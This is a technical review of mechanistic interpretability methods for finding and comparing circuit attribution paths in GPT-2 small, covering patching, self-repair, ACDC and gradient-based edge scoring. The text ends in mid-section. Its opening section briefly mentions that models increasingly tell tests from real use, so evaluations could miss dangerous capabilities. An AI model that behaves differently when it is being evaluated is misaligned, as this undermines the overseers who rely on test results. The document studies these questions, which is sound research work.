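# Stability of Circuit-Level Attribution Paths Across Prompts and Model Updates

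## What an attribution path is and what could make it change

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Attribution methods, among the field's main tools, divide a model's output into contributions from the model's parts. Some contributions reach the output directly, and others pass through later parts. An attribution path is a chain of connections from the input to the output, with a score for how much the chain contributes to some behaviour. Researchers usually find a path using one set of prompts and one version of one model. The path may change when users reword prompts or developers train the model further.

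This matters for capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides these tests into elements that include a task, a source of inputs, a template (the fixed wording of a prompt, into which the evaluator inserts each name, number or question) and a metric that turns the answers into a score. The score covers only the prompts the evaluator tried, so an evaluator who also knew which internal path produced the right answers would have some basis for guessing how the model will do on other prompts. That knowledge would be more useful now than a few years ago because, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

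### A model's output as a sum

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well that token would come next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Much of the early work on attribution paths used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between tokens. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can bring in information from a name near the beginning. An MLP block transforms only the information already at its own token. The heads and MLP blocks are called the model's components, and GPT-2 small has 156 of them.

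The components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that the model keeps for each token. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Every component reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how much follows from this simple arrangement. At the end of GPT-2 small, the stream x at the last token is just the embedding e plus 156 outputs:

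x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₅₆

The logit of a token is the dot product of x with a fixed vector u for that token. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the gap between the logits of two candidate words, say "Mary" and "John", falls apart in the same way:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (u_Mary − u_John)·e + (u_Mary − u_John)·c₁ + … + (u_Mary − u_John)·c₁₅₆

Because the gap is a sum, each term is one component's share of it. If a head's term is 1.2, that head raised the logit of "Mary" by 1.2 relative to that of "John".

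Just before the logits, the model rescales the stream (a step called layer normalisation). The scale depends on the whole sum, so the shares are exact only if the analyst holds it fixed. A bigger problem is that a head in layer 5 also changes what every later layer reads, and that influence shows up in the later components' terms instead of its own. To follow it, analysts work with edges, the connections through which later components read the outputs of earlier ones. Since everything passes through one shared stream, each component has an edge to every component downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, counting each head's three inputs separately. An attribution path is a chain of these edges.

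### Tasks, circuits and faithfulness

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, scored GPT-2 small on this task by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Over 100,000 such prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next.

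To isolate the part of the model that chooses between the names, researchers compare a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which is minimally changed so that it does not. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, corrupted the sentence by making Mary the giver in the second clause, which reverses the right answer. Hanna and colleagues instead put in a third name, such as Sally, which leaves the original two names about equally likely.

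A circuit is a small set of components and edges said to account for a model's behaviour on a task. "Said to" is there for a reason, and the usual check on the claim is faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when everything outside it is corrupted. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but, on every edge outside the circuit, substitutes the value from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit contains what matters, the right answer should survive this. Let b be the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ its score on corrupted ones and m the circuit's score. Hanna and colleagues then define normalised faithfulness as

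(m − b′) / (b − b′)

so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than a fully corrupted one. Suppose the model scores 4 on clean prompts and −4 on prompts with the names reversed, and the circuit scores 3. Its faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875. The plain ratio of 3 to 4 would have given 0.75 for the same circuit, so a faithfulness figure means little until one knows how the researcher worked it out.

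Wang and colleagues found the first large circuit of this kind, by hand, working backwards from the output. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its core finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (the S is for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. These are heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where 7.3 means head 3 of layer 7, counting from zero. Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. One attribution path in this circuit therefore runs from the second "John" through a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover to the logit of "Mary". Induction heads, fed by previous token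 heads, deliver the same duplicate signal by another route.

The last two classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, push the output away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads.

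The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. A deliberate search showed that the circuit is still incomplete, finding sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the whole of the original effect. The circuit did lead to the prediction that if the model works by detecting the duplicated name, duplicating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name first 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

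Two other tasks come up often. In subject-verb agreement, the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are", and the corrupted prompt has "key" in place of "keys". In greater-than, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32, and the corrupted prompt has 01 in place of 32. Both tasks have many right answers, so researchers usually score them by the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

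### Three things that can change

If a researcher finds one attribution path in March and a different one in June, the prompts, the model, or the measurement method may have changed. These causes are easy to confuse because any of them can change the path the researcher finds.

Replacing Mary and John with Alice and Tom in a prompt keeps its template. Reordering the names in the opening clause or rewording the whole sentence changes the template, though a human reader would still see the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes large differences between circuits for the same task to the template.

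A change of model can also mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A developer may continue training an existing model, fine-tune it (train it briefly on narrower data), or start again from new random parameters. After further training, head 9.6 is still the same head with altered weights, so it makes sense to ask whether it still copies names. After a fresh start, the label 9.6 can't be relied on to identify the head that does the same job, because, as Trott points out, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary.

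The analyst's choices can also change the path. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, meaning that the circuit found depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects edges and measures faithfulness. The corrupted prompt and the stopping point matter too. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that recovers 80% of the model's performance, while Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aimed for at least 85%. Two careful researchers could therefore extract different circuits from the same model on the same prompts. Such differences don't reflect any change in the model, and until someone has measured how large they are, a difference between March and June is hard to interpret.

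### When two paths count as the same

Even with all of that under control, "the same path" can mean at least four things.

The strictest standard for calling two circuits the same requires the same components with the same connections, or edges, between them. A looser standard requires only the same components. If one circuit connects A to B and B to C, and another connects A to B and A to C, they share all three components but only one edge.

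Looser again is the same roles, or the same algorithm. The heads may be different ones, but some head still detects the duplicate, some head still suppresses it and some head still copies the other name. Trott takes this as the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit, and calls it functional correspondence. (He also proposes comparing the heads' depth in the network, their relations to other heads, when in training they appear and which region of weight space they occupy.)

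The loosest standard requires only the same input-output function, meaning the same answers to the same prompts. Two models can meet it while running different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains each of 1 to n exactly once, so that 3, 1, 2 passes and 1, 2, 2 fails. One algorithm sorts the list and checks the result, and another looks for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva hard-coded transformers to run each algorithm, and the transformers give the same answers.

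Whether two procedures count as the "same algorithm" depends on how finely one describes them. Sun and Toneva treat sorting upwards and sorting downwards as separate interpretations within one broad family, and they acknowledge that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This criterion is precise, but it is much harder to check than whether two lists of heads match.

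Lists of edges are usually compared with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones. If two circuits of 7 edges each share 5, they contain 7 + 7 − 5 = 9 distinct edges, so the index is 5/9, or 0.56. This is lower than 5/7 because the index counts the unshared edges of both circuits. The index also ignores scores, so an edge that barely made the cutoff counts as much as the highest-scoring edge, and a slight shift in scores near the cutoff can lower the index while the main path stays the same.

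A Jaccard index should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of 1% of GPT-2 small's edges would share about three of their 325 edges, for an index of roughly 0.005. Two random selections of half its components would score about 0.33. An index of 0.33 is therefore strong evidence of more than chance overlap between two small sets of edges, but no evidence of it between two sets that each contain half the components.

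## Separating direct from indirect contributions

The sum in the previous section gives each component a share of the logit difference for what it writes towards the answer itself, and nothing for what it does to later components. A toy model with two attention heads shows how much this can miss. Let its logit difference be

LD = 0.5 + a + b

where a is what head A writes in favour of the right answer, b is what head B writes, and 0.5 stands for the rest of the model. B sits in a later layer and can read A's output. Now take two clean prompts, and on each one replace A's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, where A writes 0.

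| | A writes | B writes | LD | B writes once A is corrupted | LD once A is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Prompt 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Corrupting A causes a drop of 3.0 on both prompts. On prompt 1, A's own write accounts for only 1.0 of the drop. The other 2.0 is lost from B, which no longer receives A's signal. On prompt 2, A's own write accounts for the full 3.0. A's effect therefore runs mostly through B on prompt 1 but goes straight to the output on prompt 2, even though the total is the same.

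### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution needs only one run of the model. It reads off each component's share of the logit difference, with the normalisation scale σ frozen at the value it took in that run. For a component with output c, the share is

(u_Mary − u_John)·c / σ

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) showed that such a share is also a causal effect. Replacing the output c with another vector c*, while holding σ and every other component at their original values, changes the logit difference by (u_Mary − u_John)·(c* − c)/σ. If c* is a vector of zeros, the change is the component's share with the sign reversed, so the analyst can learn the effect of this intervention without running it.

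In the toy model, direct logit attribution correctly gives A a direct contribution of 1.0 on prompt 1 and 3.0 on prompt 2. It also gives B 2.5 on prompt 1, but doesn't show that 2.0 of this depends on A. The method also misses components that act at earlier tokens. Only a component acting at the last token can write to the prediction directly, since information at any other token has to pass through an attention head first. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit act at the second "John", so their direct share is exactly zero, however much the task depends on them.

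In very small models, researchers can derive the indirect paths algebraically. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the equation for a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and obtained a sum in which every term is a complete path from an input token to the output. One term skips the heads and can only encode which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds one more term. Because this derivation leaves out MLP blocks and layer normalisation, researchers have to intervene on full-sized models instead.

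### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value with its value from another run and measures the change in output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved one. Everything later in the model responds as it normally would. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Write LD(x) for the logit difference on the clean prompt x, LD(x′) for that on the corrupted prompt x′, and LD(x; A from x′) for a run on x in which A's output comes from x′. Then

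noising effect of A = LD(x) − LD(x; A from x′)

denoising effect of A = LD(x′; A from x) − LD(x′)

Noising A tests whether the model needs A's clean output to keep its behaviour, and denoising A tests whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour. The two results agree for the toy model on prompt 1, where noising A lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0 and denoising A raises it from 1.0 to 4.0.

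Noising and denoising often give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple circuit. If a component C fires only when both A and B are clean, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C fires when at least one of them is clean, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit without any sign of the error.

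The choice of score also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also advise against probability because it can fail to reveal components that push against the right answer. Both papers favour the logit difference, but a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

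### Path patching

Activation patching gives A the same 3.0 on both toy prompts, so it can't show which way the effect travelled. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to find the IOI circuit, changes what one component (the sender) passes to one other (the receiver). It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
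3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted run and every other attention head frozen at its clean output. Record what the receiver would read.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

The drop in the logit difference measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters. On toy prompt 1, sending A's corrupted output only to the final sum lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0, and sending it only to B lowers it from 4.0 to 2.0. The direct path therefore contributes 1.0 and the path through B contributes 2.0. On prompt 2 the same two experiments give 3.0 and 0.

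Wang and colleagues repeated this backwards through GPT-2 small. Using the output as the receiver, they found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then used the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Using the content that the S-inhibition heads copy, they found the duplicate token heads and induction heads, and one more step back led to the previous token heads. The chain described in the previous section therefore comes from a series of separate experiments, each of which depends on having picked the right receivers in the one before.

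Their version freezes the attention heads but recomputes the MLP blocks, so a signal that passes through an MLP on its way to the receiver still counts as direct. McGrath and colleagues hold the MLP blocks fixed too. The same head can therefore have different direct effects under the two definitions.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is

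f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network, so one can label the copies and feed each a different prompt:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The researcher gives the clean prompt to the copies on the paths that supposedly matter and the corrupted prompt to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

They tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns (if "Nathan" has already occurred, they help predict "athan" after "N"). The usual explanation is a two-step path from a previous token head to an induction head. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of what the induction heads do, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the heads don't matter. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads at the same tokens raised this to 48.6%.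 A path can therefore be real and still carry less than half of the effect, even for one of the best-understood mechanisms in the field and in a model far simpler than GPT-2 small.

Path patching is also slow when there are tens of thousands of edges to test, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

All three techniques are forms of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through some intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought it to language models by measuring the direct and indirect effects of components in a study of gender bias. For a component A, McGrath and colleagues define three quantities:

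- The total effect is the change in output when A changes and everything after it responds.
- The direct effect is the change when A changes and every other component keeps its original output.
- The indirect effect is the change when A keeps its original output and the later components take the outputs they would have had if A had changed.

Since the output is a sum, corrupting A can alter it in only two ways, through A's own term or through the terms of later components. With σ frozen, therefore,

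total effect = (a − a′) + Σ (c − c′)

where a′ is A's write from the corrupted prompt, the sum runs over all later components, and c′ is what each one writes once A is corrupted. The term before the sum is the direct effect and the sum is the indirect effect. On toy prompt 1 this gives 3.0 = 1.0 + 2.0. Some researchers use the identity as a shortcut. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), for example, the indirect effect is simply the total effect minus the direct one.

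The terminology is inconsistent. Much of the literature uses "natural indirect effect" for the part of the *prompt's* influence that flows through a component, with the prompt as the cause and the component as the intermediate variable. By that usage the whole 3.0 is an indirect effect, including the 1.0 that A writes straight to the output. Statisticians also disagree about the term. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that Judea Pearl's original definition corresponds to denoising, whereas the convention they follow gives the name to the noising quantity and calls the denoising one the "pure indirect effect". Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which experiment produced them.

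### Self-repair

We now add a third head, C, to the toy model. C normally writes nothing, but it writes 1.5 towards the right answer when A's signal is missing and the prompt contains that answer for C to copy. Noising A on prompt 1 then leaves a logit difference of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5, a fall of 1.5 instead of 3.0. A's measured total effect has halved, even though A does exactly what it did before.

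This is self-repair, which Wang and colleagues first saw in the backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how those heads take over. When they removed the three name movers, the logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helped preserve the answer.

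McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, on 1,209 prompts about facts. After they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally suppress the model's top prediction, also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had guessed that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

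Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, where earlier work had studied whole layers on hand-picked tasks. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely between tokens. The same head could show almost none on one token and more than its whole direct effect on another. In the second case, removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

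Part of this unevenness may come from how self-repair is defined. In the toy model, removing A on prompt 2 lowers the logit difference by 1.5, while A's direct effect is 3.0, so the self-repair is 1.5. On prompt 1 the drop is also 1.5, but the direct effect is only 1.0, so the self-repair is −0.5, which Rushing and Nanda would class as "downstream breakage". C adds the same 1.5 on both prompts, but on prompt 1 the damage to B outweighs it.

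Even the normalisation layer takes part. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller scale and every remaining logit grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right word's logit as

(S/S′ − 1)·logit − (S/S′)·(direct effect)

where S and S′ are the scales before and after, and the removed head's replacement writes nothing. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, this is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, and no other component had to do anything. They estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

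*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that components "switch on" at all, arguing that self-repair is mostly the release of an opposing force that was there all along. Suppose C in the toy model writes −1.5 whenever A is active and 0 otherwise. Removing A lowers the logit difference on prompt 1 from 2.5 to 1.0, the same drop of 1.5 as with the dormant backup. Patching A therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but direct logit attribution on the intact model would.

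To test the idea, they varied the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements to judge, and identified one or two neurons per model that carried slightly over half of the verdict. They then set those neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then jump. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line,

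E(λ) = own + γλ

with a negative slope γ. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, and the other 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

This is good evidence against a sharp switch, at least for true-or-false verdicts read off a single token. It is weaker evidence for a strictly linear relationship, as they acknowledge, because the extra doses lay between the fitted ones and another smooth curve might have fit them as well. They also report that in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could reach follow the law, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as "dormant", but their figures are reasonably consistent with this, since the backups already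 contributed 0.57 with the name movers in place and contributed more as more name movers were removed.

The dispute matters for attribution paths because a standing counterweight is active in the intact model, so a good method should find its edges on ordinary prompts, whereas a true backup's path exists only after part of the model has been ablated.

### Why effects need not add up

Suppose C is again a dormant backup. On prompt 1, noising A alone causes a drop of 1.5, and noising C alone causes no drop because C was writing nothing. Noising both causes a drop of 3.0, twice the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues measured almost the same ratio in the real circuit, where removing the name movers and backups together had 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

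Total effects can also sum to more than the effect of noising the components together. Without C, noising A lowers the metric by 3.0 and noising B lowers it by 2.0, which sum to 5.0. Noising both lowers it by only 3.0, because A's total effect already includes B's 2.0. This double counting occurs in any chain of components. Total effects therefore shouldn't be treated as shares of a whole, although direct effects can be while σ is frozen.

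Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the general account. Noising and denoising the same component differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

With the backup present, noising A on prompt 1 gives 1.5. Denoising A still gives 3.0, because the corrupted prompt contains nothing for C to copy, so the interaction is −1.5. They measured these effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Name mover 9.9 ranked first of the 144 heads by denoising effect (2.58) but twelfth by noising effect (0.29). By contrast, the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads had denoising effects close to zero, and nearly all of their noising effect was interaction, because restoring a duplicate signal achieves little when the rest of the model sees three unrelated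 names.

In the same paper, patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 heads in the circuit. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was patched, so no single number describes their contribution.

### The corrupted prompt is part of the measurement

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If a component has the same output on both, swapping it changes nothing and its score is zero, even if the task would be impossible without it. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different corruptions of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" can trace:

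| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the particular names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the right name |
| Mary and John … Mary | The identity of the right name, whose position stays the same |
| John and Mary … Alice | The fact that one name occurs twice |

Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads using two kinds of corrupted prompt. When the repeated name stood in a different position, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads, but when a different name was repeated in the same position, the drop was under 8%. Had they used only the second kind of prompt, they could reasonably have left those heads out of the circuit.

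The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how much noising and denoising disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction term can be no larger than the product of three things: how much the component's output differs between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component differs, and how sharply the rest of the model curves between the two. The term is therefore small when the prompts are nearly alike. When they corrupted IOI prompts by swapping the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

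Nearly identical prompts are not always the best choice. Under the name swap, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 heads in GPT-2 small, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. The disagreement shrinks partly because the prompts no longer test the mechanism that caused it. Two teams that study the same model with different corrupted prompts can therefore report different paths, and both can be right about the contrast they chose.

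## Scoring every connection in a model

Researchers have automated the search for a circuit in two main ways. The first is to corrupt each edge in turn and measure the change in output. The second, which takes much less computation, is to use gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting each edge and keep the edges with the highest scores. Both methods involve choices that can change the circuit even when the model and the task stay the same.

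### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that starts from the whole model and deletes whatever it can:

1. Start at the output and pick one edge leading into it.
2. Replace the value on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model on the clean prompt.
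3. If the predictions barely change, delete the edge for good, so that it carries the corrupted value in every later test. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for every other edge into that component, then move back to the next component.

To decide what counts as "barely", ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over the next token lies from another. It is zero when the two match:

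D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

Write G for the full model, H for the circuit as it currently stands, and H−e for that circuit without edge e. ACDC deletes e if

D(G‖H−e) − D(G‖H) < τ

where the analyst sets the threshold τ. Each deletion can add almost τ to the divergence, so a run that deletes thousands of edges can drift a long way from the full model without any single step doing much damage.

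On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. ACDC's results depend heavily on the threshold τ. On IOI, a τ of 0.0575 left nine heads, all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but no negative name movers or previous token heads. Lowering τ to about 0.004 recovered both classes, but the resulting 443-edge circuit also contained many heads absent from the manual circuit.

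The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose the model gives the right answer whenever at least one of two inputs, A and B, is clean. If ACDC tests A's edge first, the answer stays right and ACDC deletes the edge. B is then the only clean input left, so ACDC keeps its edge. If ACDC tests B's edge first, it keeps A's instead. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model of this kind and confirmed that ACDC finds only one of the two inputs. Two runs on the same model and prompts can therefore return different circuits that both reproduce the answer.

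ACDC is also slow, because every test needs a new run of the model. One IOI search took 8 minutes on a high-end GPU, using 50 prompts from a single template and treating each head's three inputs as one. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. ACDC tests each edge only once, so the number of tests grows with the number of edges, which is roughly the square of the number of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) instead describes the compute as exponential in the number of components.

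### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Syed and colleagues replaced the tests with a calculation, edge attribution patching (EAP). The gradient of a metric M with respect to a component's input is the rate at which M changes as that input changes. Multiplying this rate by the size of the change gives an estimate of the effect. For an edge from component u to component v,

EAP score = (z_u − z′_u) · ∇_v M(x)

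where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v M(x) is the gradient at v's input on the clean prompt x. A positive score means that the edge raises the metric.

The saving is possible because v reads the sum of everything upstream from the residual stream, so one gradient at v's input can be used for every edge into v. One forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 scores is then a single dot product.

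The estimate is exact only if M responds linearly to the edge. Suppose M = tanh(3a), where the activation a is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The true effect is tanh(3) − tanh(0) = 0.995. The gradient is 3(1 − tanh²(3a)), which is 3.0 at a = 0 and 0.03 at a = 1. EAP uses the gradient at the clean end, so it gives a score of 0.03 and misses almost the whole effect. Using the gradient at the corrupted end would give 3.0, about three times the true effect.

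The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions move from its predictions on the clean prompt. On the clean prompt itself, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge. EAP therefore can't use this metric, which ACDC relies on.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the results of actual patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and by their fit, EAP's estimates were about twice the true effects. EAP still recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This is possible because a method can misjudge the size of effects and still rank the right edges near the top. Both papers also acknowledge that human-found circuits are an imperfect benchmark.

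### Averaging the gradient between the two prompts

Hanna and colleagues dealt with the flat ends by also taking gradients in between. Their method, EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), blends the two prompts' embeddings in m steps and averages the gradient over them:

EAP-IG score = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The experiments used m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP but still much faster than ACDC. The KL divergence can be used again because the blended prompts differ from the clean one.

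On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, though the task needs it, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this. Its scores also correlated better than EAP's with real patching scores on all six tasks in the main comparison, always above 0.8. But EAP-IG isn't a full substitute for real patching. On IOI with the logit difference, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

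In the tanh example, averaging the gradient gives exactly 0.995 if a moves from 0 to 1 at a constant rate. But EAP-IG blends the prompts' embeddings, and a is computed many nonlinear layers later, so its rate of change may vary. If a is the square of the blend fraction, for example, it is only 0.25 when the prompts are half blended. It then spends many steps near 0, where the gradient is large, and the average is about 1.65.

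Conductance corrects this by weighting each gradient by how far the activation actually moved in that step. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses it in a method called CEAP (conductance-based EAP). With K steps, the score for an activation a is

conductance = Σ ∇_a M(x_k) · (a_{k+1} − a_k), for k = 0 to K − 1

where x_k is the blended input at step k and a_k is the activation there. Four steps of the tanh example show the difference:

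| Step | a at the start | a moves by | Gradient at the start | Integrated gradients adds | Conductance adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Total | | | | 2.02 | 1.46 |

Integrated gradients gives every step the same weight of 0.25, including the first, in which *a* barely changes. Four steps are too few for either method, because each step uses the gradient at its start, where the curve is steepest. With 200 steps, the number used in the CEAP experiments on GPT-2, the totals come within 0.01 of 1.65 and 0.995, so only conductance recovers the true effect.

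### What the conductance theorem covers

The CEAP paper also proves a theorem that separates the two methods. Suppose a function is a sum of branches, F = f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂) + …, and its input moves from the corrupted value to the clean one. Corrupting branch b alone then changes F by Δf_b. A scoring method satisfies additive order preservation if it always ranks the branches by the size of these changes:

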